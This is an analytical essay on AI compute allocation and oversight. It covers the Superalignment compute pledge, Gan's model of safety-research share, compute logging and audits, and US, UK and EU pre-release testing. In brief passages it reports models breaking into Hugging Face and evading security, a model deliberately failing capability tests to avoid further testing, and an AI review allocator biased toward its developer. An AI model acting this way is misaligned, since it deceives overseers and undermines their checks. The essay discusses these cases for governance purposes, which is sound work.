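Even if Anthropic does give up the 50,000 chips, they are a small part of the deal. At $5 per chip per hour, running them all month would bring in about $180 million, roughly 6% of the $3.1 billion that Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX each month. Replacing older chips as newer ones arrive would also be a normal use of a short contract.

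The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* gives some evidence of surplus elsewhere. It draws on conversations with brokers, who arrange deals between buyers and sellers of chips. Brokers are well placed to notice the first surplus servers, but they don't see the servers that companies are still using, so their accounts are a poor measure of how common surplus is. Market rents had fallen 9% to 24% from their autumn peaks, depending on the chip. But compute was still in demand, and rents for the B200, a Blackwell chip, were 48% higher than in late August.

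Like the review team's unused days, surplus compute wouldn't prove that a company had bought too much, because a buyer who correctly stops at the 50% point will have idle compute about half the time. Judging the decision requires knowing how much demand the company expected when it signed and how much money it thought it could recover from idle chips, and Anthropic hasn't published either.

### A government reserve of compute

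Governments face a version of the same problem, because they may suddenly need to run advanced AI in a crisis. On 26 May 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress asking for "strategic compute". Lehane (2026) describes this as a dedicated, ready supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff that the government could use to run the most advanced models. He compares it with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the oil the US government keeps in case of supply disruptions, but acknowledges that the two differ.

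In his letter, Lehane reasonably argues that a government that waits for an emergency to buy compute will be too late, because AI models improve within months and new compute takes much longer to install. He cites a New York Times report from four days earlier, whose headline said the White House had approved $9 billion for spy agencies to catch up on AI. He argues that the problem needs more than a one-time funding request.

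OpenAI would also benefit commercially, because it supplies models to the government and more government compute would give it more places to run them. The letter also promotes two of its cybersecurity programmes. These interests are a reason to be careful with OpenAI's view of how costly a shortage would be, though they don't make its argument wrong. Under the newsvendor rule, if a shortage costs the government ten times as much as a surplus, it should buy until it has a 91% chance of having enough. If the two cost the same, it should stop at 50%.

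Chips are much harder to stockpile than oil. Oil stored for ten years still does the same job, but a chip that old may be too slow for the newest models or too expensive to run. Lehane accepts that the government's compute would have to be "refreshable", which makes it a recurring expense. If a $9 billion stock of chips needed replacing every five years, replacing them would cost an average of $1.8 billion a year, even if no crisis ever came.

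Chips held for an emergency can also be used in the meantime, whereas a barrel of oil can be burned only once. The government could use them for ordinary research and interrupt that work in an emergency, much as Anthropic has paused training when customers needed its chips. Lehane describes a similar case, in which Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, could run OpenAI's o3 model for national security research because the supercomputer already existed when the model became available.

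The government could instead pay commercial data centres for the right to take over some of their chips in a crisis. It would avoid buying hardware that soon goes out of date, and the owners would have a reason to keep replacing their chips. But Lehane wants compute that is dedicated, secure and under government control. A commercial data centre might not be secure enough for classified work, so the government would probably still need some machines of its own.

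## Setting aside a share of compute for safety research

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people, and promised to reserve "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for this work. Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members.

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never received anything close to 20%. One added that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

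These readings give very different amounts of compute when a company is growing quickly. Suppose OpenAI had 100 chips in July 2023 and doubled its total every year. Safety work would then get the following numbers of chips.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all chips | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |
| 20% of the 2023 chips every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
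| 5% of the 2023 chips every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| The same total, mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

The words "secured to date" rule out the first row, though the pledge is easy to misremember that way. Even 20 chips in every year would be only 2.5% of the company's compute by the fourth year.

In practice, the team got its compute through the same process as everyone else. OpenAI set compute budgets each quarter, and between budget meetings researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects. Kahn's sources said the team's regular budget was far below 20% and that senior managers routinely rejected its flex requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the compute shortage prevented its more ambitious work.

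Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the team's co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted as a member of OpenAI's board to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. The sources said Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Either way, the team's compute seems to have depended on who was asking for it, which a reserved share is supposed to prevent.

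The sources were anonymous, and none gave a figure for what the team received. But they agreed on the main point, which matches what Jan Leike, the other co-leader, indicated when he resigned.

OpenAI didn't comment to Kahn. Later in 2024, it told US senators that it was keeping its promise, which it said had always covered safety work across the company and not just one team. The original announcement partly supports this, since it called Superalignment the company's main bet but said many teams were expected to contribute. But OpenAI didn't tell the senators how much compute safety work had received. Its account and the sources' account could both be true, because a company that plans to deliver most of the compute in the last year can't break its promise until July 2027. The pledge could have been checked in 2024 only if it had included a figure for that year.

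### What safety research gets now

Anthropic estimated that safety received about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026, one of the few published figures for safety's share of compute (cited in Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). The estimate relies on best-effort labels, and one week may not be typical. If research took about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute, as its spending in the first half of the year suggests, safety research got roughly 4% of the total. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other prominent researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

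OpenAI has reported on staff time instead. According to its *Research acceleration*, researchers' documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, as the company hired people and existing researchers moved into the area. The growth sped up after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. These figures don't show whether compute for this work also rose. If it stayed the same, the compute per week of safety work fell by 44%.

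After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of what its most powerful models do, to catch attempts to steal data or get around security. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports the company's estimate of the extra compute this takes. That compute is used for monitoring and shouldn't be counted as a safety research budget. *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, an article in the Russian magazine Profile, explains that the figure is 20% of the compute that the monitored models use, not of OpenAI's total. If those models used 30% of the company's compute, monitoring them would take another 6% of the total.

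Monitoring may prevent a lot of harm, but it applies to existing models and does little to make the next one safer. If Anthropic used a similar amount of compute for monitoring and counted it as safety research, it could more than double its reported share without running any new experiments.

### A model of the trade-off

More compute for safety research leaves less for other uses. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model to work out where the extra compute should come from and when a company should spend it.

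The model follows one company from when AI can fully automate coding to when it outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. At full speed this takes 18 months, during which the company's compute doubles every six months. The company puts 50% of its compute into capability research (work that makes models more powerful), 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers.

The speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of the compute it gets, so halving its share cuts its speed by about 29%. Because the company's compute keeps growing, this slowdown delays the end of the period by only about four months.

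The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of the risk builds up each month that the company runs a powerful AI system, and part comes with each increase in capability, however long the increase takes. Slowing down therefore adds more months of risk but doesn't change the risk from each increase.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces all later danger by a factor of e<sup>−*S*</sup>. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the danger from then on. The speed of learning depends on the share of compute that safety research gets, *s*:

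learning = ½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%)

At the starting share of 5%, learning equals 1. The first ½ is what the company would learn with no dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use. Doubling the share to 10% raises learning by about a fifth, to ½ + ½ × 1.41, or 1.21.

This is still worth having because the benefits accumulate. At the learning speed Gan uses, a year of safety research on 5% of compute reduces later danger to 36% of what it would be without the knowledge gained, and a year on 10% reduces it to 29%.

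A regulator in the model chooses the split that minimizes total danger, within two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the value they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months of service. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the company.

The value customers get from compute also rises with its square root, so the first cuts reduce that value only mildly. Cutting customers' share from 45% to 35.2% removes 22% of their compute but only 11.5% of the value. By imposing the whole 11.5% loss, the regulator can raise safety's share from 5% to 14.8%.

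### Who should give up the compute

Taking compute from customers worsens their service immediately, but new models still arrive on time. Taking it from capability research spares customers at first but delays every later model, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each one arrives. A unit of compute moved to safety from capability research therefore removes 25% more danger than one moved from customers.

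The delay matters to customers because, in the model, capability research stops at the end of the period and frees the compute it was using. If customers can use all of it, their share jumps from 45% to 95%, so any delay makes them wait longer for a much better service. But they may not be able to use it, perhaps because the company built the data centres for training, in which case a delay only makes them wait longer for better models.

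Gan compares how much danger each source removes per unit of value that customers lose.

| Source of the extra safety compute | Customers can later use 95% | Customers can later use only 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Capability research | 0.062 | 0.111 |

Compute for extra safety research can come from customers' share or from capability research, and the two sources are equally good when customers could use 63.5% of the company's compute after the period ends. If customers could use more than that, the compute should come from their share. If they could use less, some of it should come from capability research. If customers can never use more than 45%, the best fixed split leaves them at 45% and cuts capability research from 50% to about 41%, which delays the end of the period by about five weeks.

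The 63.5% depends heavily on how much compute capability research has to begin with. A company that devotes a large share of its compute to capability research can give up a percentage point of it with less delay. Gan finds that if this share is above 64%, the compute for safety should come from capability research, regardless of how much customers could use later.

Anthropic may be such a company. At least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that the company should get extra safety compute by slowing capability research. But that 73% includes compute for people who use Claude for free. Tom's Hardware estimates that the figure is about 66% without them, and this still includes safety research and Anthropic's internal use of its models. Capability research alone could easily be below 64%. Estimates that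 Gan cites put OpenAI's research share at about three-quarters in 2024 and about half in 2025, so applying the model could lead to a different recommendation within a year.

The result is even more sensitive to how customers value the service. Gan assumes that value rises with the square root of compute. If it levels off faster, each further cut hurts customers more, and taking the compute from capability research soon becomes the model's best option in every case. Studies of how buyers respond to the price of AI models suggest that value does level off faster, although they measure short-run behaviour. The direction of this effect is more useful than the exact threshold, and it implies that further cuts should generally not fall on customers who have already lost a lot of service.

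This also applies when the regulator wants to do much more. If it lets customers lose more than about 30% of their value, capability research becomes the better source of the next unit of safety compute, even if customers could use all the compute the research frees later.

### Why the model spends on safety early

The regulator can lower the danger further, for the same loss to customers, by changing safety research's share of compute over time. Under all the rules below, the extra compute comes from customers, and capability research keeps its 50%.

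| Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% until capability is 30% of the way to the end, then 5% | 52.1% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by halfway | 51.0% |

Using compute for safety research early works better than using it later because the knowledge it produces protects against almost all of the danger, most of which comes late. Customers also lose less, since the company has less compute at the start and its models are weaker, so each percentage point of its compute is worth less to them. Changing the share just once gets most of the benefit, which helps a regulator that can't adjust the rules every month. Cotton-Barratt also favoured early safety work, though mainly because few people would have time to help if advanced AI arrived soon.

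If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the best of these schedules cuts it to about 14%. All these percentages follow from assumptions about how dangerous AI is, and are not estimates of the danger. Gan took most of the assumptions from an example in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) by AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The project supposed that a full-speed takeoff would carry a 75% chance of an AI takeover and that strict regulation could reduce this to around 40%. It offered these numbers only as an illustration and said it was highly uncertain.

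Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, and sets the productivity of safety research to match. Gan therefore assumes that safety research works well, so the model isn't evidence that it does. Under this assumption, the best schedule leaves a 51% chance of catastrophe. That rises to 58% if the same pause would reduce the risk only to 50%, and falls to 43% if the pause would reduce the risk to 30%.

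The case for early spending also has a weakness, because the main version of the model assumes that better AI speeds up only capability research, which becomes ten times as fast by the end for the same compute. The AI Futures Project expects smarter AI to be useful for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) as well, and it would rather slow development late, when each extra month is worth more. Gan calculates that safety research would have to become more than three times as productive over the period before it could make sense to raise safety's share of compute relative to customers'. If AI speeds up safety research anywhere near as much as Gan assumes it speeds up capability research, that condition is met, and saving some of the compute for later could be better.

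### Fixing the share before knowing how well safety research works

A regulator might want to learn more about safety research before reserving compute for it. Gan uses 13 versions of the model to test what the regulator would lose by choosing a fixed split immediately. In some versions, safety research is less productive than expected, or its results stop working as AI models become more powerful. In others, the danger continues after the 18 months.

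In the ten versions where safety research doesn't also make models more capable, committing early raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points over the best fixed split that a fully informed regulator could choose. The increase is small because the harm to customers depends on how much compute they lose, not on what safety researchers discover with it. The regulator therefore knows in advance how much compute it can set aside. Roughly the same split is best whether safety research is strong or weak, so waiting to find out which it is has almost no option value.

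In the other three versions, safety research also speeds up capability research. A unit of compute spent on safety advances capability as much as 0.2 units spent on capability directly. Better models then arrive sooner than the regulator planned for, so customers lose less. A regulator that knew this would set aside more compute for safety research. A regulator that fixed the split without knowing about this effect could leave the chance of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary.

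The regulator should therefore try to find out whether safety work also makes models more powerful. In the model, knowing this in advance eliminates the 5.9-point loss when customers can use all the freed compute. Knowing whether safety research is weak doesn't reduce that loss.

Even when little is lost by fixing a split in advance, the outcome can still be bad. In the version where danger continues at its full level after the 18 months, the chosen split leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe, and no available alternative is better. Gan tested only splits that stay the same throughout, so a regulator that could revise its rules might gain more from waiting or learning. The result is a good reason to reserve some compute before the science is settled, but it is little help in deciding how much.

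### Publishing safety work so that nobody has to classify it

The AI Futures Project proposes much larger changes than those in Gan's main examples. Its plan would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for capability research. The group would introduce these minimums by the time AI can fully automate coding.

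A regulator enforcing a 25% minimum would normally have to decide which projects count as safety research. The group thinks this would be very difficult, because companies know far more about their projects than a regulator does and most research mixes safety and commercial aims. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell.

Its solution is to make companies publish whatever they do with the reserved compute, including the results and most of the code. A company could still use the compute to make its models more powerful, but it would pay the whole cost and its rivals would benefit equally. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published its work. A company could also meet the requirement by giving compute to outside safety nonprofits.

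A publication requirement can also hinder safety research. Some of the most useful experiments involve a company's newest models and production code, which the company may leave out if it has to reveal them. The group would therefore exempt code that exposes a model's design and let auditors approve other exceptions. It also suggests starting with a minimum of 5% of compute, which is low enough to do little damage if companies use all of it for capability research, and raising the minimum as the rules improve.

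Publication removes much of the reason to do capability research with the reserved compute, but it gives a reluctant company no reason to do good safety research. The company could meet its quota with large experiments that produce no useful findings.

Even honest safety work would speed up AI somewhat. In its projections, the group assumed that the 25% of compute used for safety would advance capability as much as another 5% used for capability research. This is the same one-fifth ratio as in Gan's model, and it would double effective capability research from 5% of compute to 10%.

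### Logging and auditing how companies use compute

Any rule that sets aside a share of compute for safety research needs an accurate record of how compute was used, which companies don't appear to keep yet. Gan quotes Anthropic telling investors that it plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The safety accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 calls for internal controls and independent auditors, but doesn't set a share of compute for safety research.

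*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how companies could produce such an account. The scheme is mainly meant to check whether a company has slowed its capability research, but it would also show how much compute is left for other research. Romeo Dean also worked on the AI Futures Project's proposals.

The company first logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records who ran the job, when, for how many hours, and on which type of chip. For research jobs, the entry also includes the code, the data, and links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For customer requests, it records which model answered and whether the company later used the exchange for training, and it includes a transcript unless an agreement with the customer forbids it.

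The company then converts hours on different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs into categories, using both AI and human reviewers. The result might look like this made-up example from Dean and Larsen.

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results used for training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Research that doesn't advance capability | 4% |
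| Idle | 7% |

Customer requests used for training are listed separately because they help to build the next model. Counting them as capability research brings its share of compute to 66%. In a second example, where the company has slowed down, that share falls to 20% and customers get 51%.

The company would publish these figures, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods and an estimate of the error. It would also describe a random sample of around 30 projects from the category of research that doesn't advance capability, with bigger projects more likely to be chosen. An outside auditor would check the report. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it where false statements carry a penalty, eventually in their financial reports. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the numbers more carefully, for fear of signing something untrue.

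If a tenth of the compute in that line really went to capability research, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be about 45% for one report, but another sample would follow two weeks later. The auditor also needs to see the code, because a company could describe such a project misleadingly.

Dean and Larsen acknowledge that the basic scheme isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have a strong reason to cheat. Two of their biggest worries are that companies could use outside compute that never enters the log, or label capability research as something else. They argue that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were trying hard to get around the rules, but nobody has yet tried this at an AI company.

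With an error of that size, an auditor could still confirm that capability research had fallen from 66% of compute to 20%, but would have much more trouble checking a promise about safety research. In the example, 4% of compute goes to research that doesn't advance capability, which is less than the possible error if the 6% is a share of all compute. If a company reported doubling that 4% to 8%, the auditor might be unable to tell whether it had changed at all.

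The categories also fit safety research badly. Dean and Larsen count a job as capability research if it has any positive effect on capability, even if it also makes models safer. They concede that this is hard to define precisely and that many cases are borderline. Their broad definition makes it harder to disguise capability research as safety work, which matters most for verifying a slowdown. But it puts safety projects that also improve capability in the same category as training a more powerful model. The category for other research could include projects unrelated to safety, such as using the company's chips to study proteins.

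If a regulator capped the capability line, companies would have a reason to cut the mixed projects along with everything else in it, even though some of those projects might be their most valuable safety work. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that accounting standards for AI should leave companies little room to game them and should avoid discouraging work that reduces risk. Those aims conflict here, because a narrower definition of capability research would protect the mixed projects but also make it easier for companies to keep capability work out of the capped line.

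## Which models government institutes test before release

Most governments need a company's cooperation to test its models. In the United States and Britain, the developer decides whether a government institute sees a model before release, and the institute decides how much staff time to spend on it. The European Union instead requires developers to test their most advanced models, so its regulator mainly decides how much testing to demand.

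### Money, staff and legal power

The US centre, called CAISI until the autumn of 2026, belongs to the Commerce Department. According to Transformer, a government loan raised its 2026 budget from the usual $10 million to about $15 million. The loan probably explains why Transformer puts the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) at almost six times the American one, while ABC News reported eight times. Both ratios imply that Britain spends roughly $80–90 million a year on AISI, which also has more than three times as many staff as the US centre.

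Congress may narrow the gap slightly. A bill that a House committee considered in June 2026 would raise the centre's budget to $20 million, the most that current House limits allow. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the centre could then do roughly what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". A separate draft bill would authorise $100 million, but its sponsors hadn't introduced it by the summer.

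Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased models. It's hard to tell how much work that was, because one evaluation might be a day of running a benchmark and another a month of trying to misuse the model. If the centre spread 40 evaluations evenly over two years, it finished between one and two a month. Developers often gave the centre versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could see what a model could do, not just what it refused to do.

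AISI can't force companies to hand over models either, but its tests seem to have had more effect. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, the companies' safety documents listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none from CAISI. This comparison may be unfair to CAISI, which could have reported its findings privately. AISI also has better connections within its own government. AISI's chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the national cybersecurity agency.

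The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal backing. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the large-scale risks those models might create (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*). Developers therefore have to find most of the testers and compute themselves. This makes the Office's budget and headcount a poor guide to how much testing happens in Europe, whereas the budgets and headcounts of the US and British institutes limit what those governments can do.

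### The US decisions of 2026

In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. On 5 May, under his successor, Chris Fall, the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let it test models before and after release, including in classified facilities and with experts from other agencies. It already had relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. Later that month, White House officials told the centre to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order, according to Hindustan Times.

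President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It gave agencies until 1 August to write a framework for testing advanced models, and made participation voluntary for developers. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the order has national security agencies build a classified test of hacking ability and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models reach it. The government then asks for up to 30 days' access to these "covered frontier models" before their developers share them with trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

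Soon after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI kept testing models internally, but five months later it still wasn't publishing its assessments.

Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities, and his office seems to have run its own tests only days before the block. Transformer reports that these tests had little influence on the decision, which it attributes to a struggle among people close to the president, including chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department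 to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

The models' danger may not have been the only reason for the block. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026), citing the news agency UPI, describes the restrictions as temporary and says they followed a dispute involving Anthropic's models and the Pentagon.

The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, and CAISI again had only a minor role. Because the centre had stopped publishing, outsiders couldn't check whether its results supported the government's decision on any of the three models.

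Fall resigned in July after three months in the job, and the Commerce official who oversees the centre took over temporarily (CNA's *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News.

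Supporters of the move think it could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Its testers might also have more influence than they had in June if they worked closer to decision-makers. Critics worry that the White House could change or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes. Without published reports, anyone outside government would find this difficult to notice.

### What each way of choosing misses

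| How a model gets selected | Where | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer offers it | US centre, UK institute | Models from developers that refuse |
| It might threaten national security | US centre | Harm to ordinary users |
| It scores highly on a secret hacking test | Executive Order 14409 | Models that are dangerous in other ways |
| Its training used a lot of compute | EU AI Act | Capable models that needed less compute |

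Voluntary access works best with developers that expect their models to do well in the tests. A developer that suspects its model has a serious fault has more to lose from a test, although refusing one may also look suspicious. The institutes can test a rival country's model without permission if its developer publishes it for anyone to download, but only after release.

A hacking test measures danger more directly than training compute does, but someone has to run it before knowing whether a model qualifies for further testing. It therefore works as an initial screen, though it is hard to notice when it wrongly clears a model. For example, a model that is mediocre at hacking might still help someone make a biological weapon, and this test wouldn't detect that.

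Compute is easier to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a model is in the most demanding category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A model trained with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations is above that threshold, but if a rival uses better methods to produce the same abilities with a quarter of the compute, its model falls below the threshold at 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The Act lets the Commission add models below the threshold, but it first has to find out that they are dangerous.

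The EU's compute threshold is public, so a developer can work out in advance whether it applies, but the American rule is in a framework that was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)). The White House said that it had finished the framework on time, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that officials would discuss it with companies on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they hadn't seen the details of the final version before that meeting. According to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian article based on reporting by Axios, only developers and researchers who need the selection criteria and the test method will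 get them.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the test itself secret, because a developer who knew it could train a model to score just below the threshold. The reason for keeping the general criteria secret is less clear. A company that can't tell whether its next model will be covered can't easily set aside 30 days before launch, and a company the White House didn't brief has to decide whether to volunteer for a process it hasn't seen.

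The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It suggests bringing in government-funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on AI companies for money and already have secure buildings and technical staff. This would make the process more independent, but those staff presumably have other work, and AI reviews would take capacity from it.

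A bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 10 November would make NSA review compulsory for covered models. Reviews would take up to 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations. But if the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. If the NSA could review two models at a time, each review took 30 days, and five models arrived on the same day, it would finish only four by day 60, even with the extension. The order of review would therefore determine which model could be released unreviewed. The bill would also require a review after each substantial modification, which could add many more reviews.

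### How much testing a risk justifies

EU law requires regulators to act proportionately, which means they can't impose a burden greater than its purpose justifies. Mougan and colleagues apply this principle to AI evaluations. Several of them work at the AI Office and they draw on its workshops, but they write in a personal capacity. Under the proportionality principle, an evaluation has to meet three conditions.

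A test must be suitable, meaning it provides useful information about a particular risk. A test is unsuitable if every new model passes it, because it can't detect any improvement, or if it is so artificial that its results don't apply to real conditions.

The test must also be necessary, meaning that any less burdensome test would be less informative. The burden includes compute, staff time, disruption to the business and access to sensitive parts of the model.

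Finally, it must be balanced, meaning the burden can't clearly outweigh the value of the information. The same test can be a heavier burden for a small company than for a large one. Regulators can also consider whether a company caused its own difficulties, so a developer that left one week for testing before launch would have a weak case for a shorter test.

Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software security flaws. A regulator could start with the quickest test and go further only if the results were worrying or unclear. This table uses made-up numbers to show how much review time that might save with ten models.

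| Test | What the model has to do | Review-days per model | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Find flaws planted in code that it is shown | 1 | 10 |
| BountyBench | Do a range of realistic hacking tasks | 8 | 4 |
| CyberGym | Find and exploit flaws in a much larger and more varied set | 30 | 2 |

The tests take 102 review-days in total (10 + 32 + 60), compared with 300 for giving CyberGym to all ten models. Stopping after a failed first test makes sense because a model that can't find a flaw when shown where to look is unlikely to find one in a large, unfamiliar program. But a model that recognises the test and fails on purpose would avoid the other 38 days of testing. Mougan and colleagues want a model to fail "convincingly and unambiguously" before testers rule out a higher risk, and they put considerable weight on continuing until testers are confident enough in their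 estimate.

The method relies heavily on judgement. One test may be more realistic and another more precise, and no single number measures how informative each is. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to weigh information against burden. The method also needs an estimate of the risk, and Fry (2025) argues in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that nobody can calculate the risk of some AI technologies.

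Proportionality also applies to one model at a time. It protects developers from excessive testing, but a regulator with enough staff for only one 30-day test still needs a priority rule when two models require it.

### Letting AI systems allocate reviews

Nicholas Caputo, who studies AI governance at Oxford, suggests that an AI system could help with this choice. Caputo's *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) considers how a company should divide its limited capacity for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults). This requires combining huge amounts of information about where risks might arise. An AI system might do this better than people and be less attached to old assumptions about which risks matter.

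Caputo takes the safeguards from American administrative law, which deals with a similar problem when Congress gives power to agencies that know more than it does and may have slightly different goals. Congress has to give the agencies a clear principle, and courts can check whether an agency gave its real reasons and considered the evidence, even if the judges don't understand the technical details. An AI system that allocates reviews could work under similar rules. People would set the principle, the system would explain each decision, and a person would have to approve any very large change. People might also keep some decisions, such as how much risk is acceptable.

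The team with 60 review-days could tell its allocation system to avert as much expected harm as possible while spending at least six days a month on AI systems chosen at random. The team's head could insist on approving any change that moves more than 10% of the review-days at once. But if the allocation system moved 3% a month away from one developer's models, it would have moved 36% after a year without anyone's approval. The limit should therefore apply to the total change since a person last approved the allocation.

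A further danger is that one of the developers under review may have built the AI system. It could favour that developer's models, perhaps without anyone intending it, and still give plausible reasons for its choices. Caputo hopes researchers will be able to inspect an AI system's reasoning more closely than anyone can inspect an official's. That would make delegation safer, but the inspection methods it depends on are still unproven. He describes his analysis as preliminary.

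People don't always meet these conditions either. When the US government blocked Mythos and Fable, it had no public rule for selecting models, and CAISI wasn't allowed to publish the test results.

### Who will do the audits

Demand for reviewers is about to rise. Under the White House accord, independent auditors are supposed to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended (Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). In December, the accord's six signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028. Some of the specialists needed for these audits are already working as embedded evaluators, who spend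 months at a time inside a company.

There seems to be no reliable public count of people who can do this work, but the reviews already described give some idea of the demand. If each of the six companies had one review a year the size of METR's 11-week stay at Anthropic, the reviews would take about 1,320 review-days, or six people working full time. If the reviews were instead the size of Apollo Research's four-month project at OpenAI, they would take about 3,000 review-days, or 14 people.

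Fourteen people is very few for companies this rich, but at most fourteen worked on METR's three-week assessment in March and the summer investigation at OpenAI combined. The testing organisations and government institutes employ more people than that, though many are already busy. The shortage will also be worse when deadlines coincide. If six companies all need an auditor by 31 December, a tester who could have done two audits a few months apart may have time for only one.

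The number of specialists the accord requires will depend on what the companies count as an audit. An ordinary accounting firm could check that a company has written rules and follows them, but far fewer people could tell whether a model is hiding what it can do. The companies will also choose the auditors, as they already choose their outside assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticises that existing practice.

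Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the November bill, argues that outside testers can't replace government reviews because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. But the government could have trouble keeping its own testers. ABC News reports that people have already left the US centre, and any who stay will soon be able to apply for jobs at auditors working for some of the world's richest companies.

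## Halting training and releases when safety work falls behind

A review team can try to reduce the number of systems that need review instead of spending less time on each. In *The Bread and Butter Problem in AI Policy*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, compares safety and security talent to butter and AI development to bread. There are too few specialists for all the companies, models and products that need them, so each gets too little of their time. More people have gone into safety work, but AI development has grown faster. Brundage expects officials to have the same trouble assessing a huge number of companies and products.

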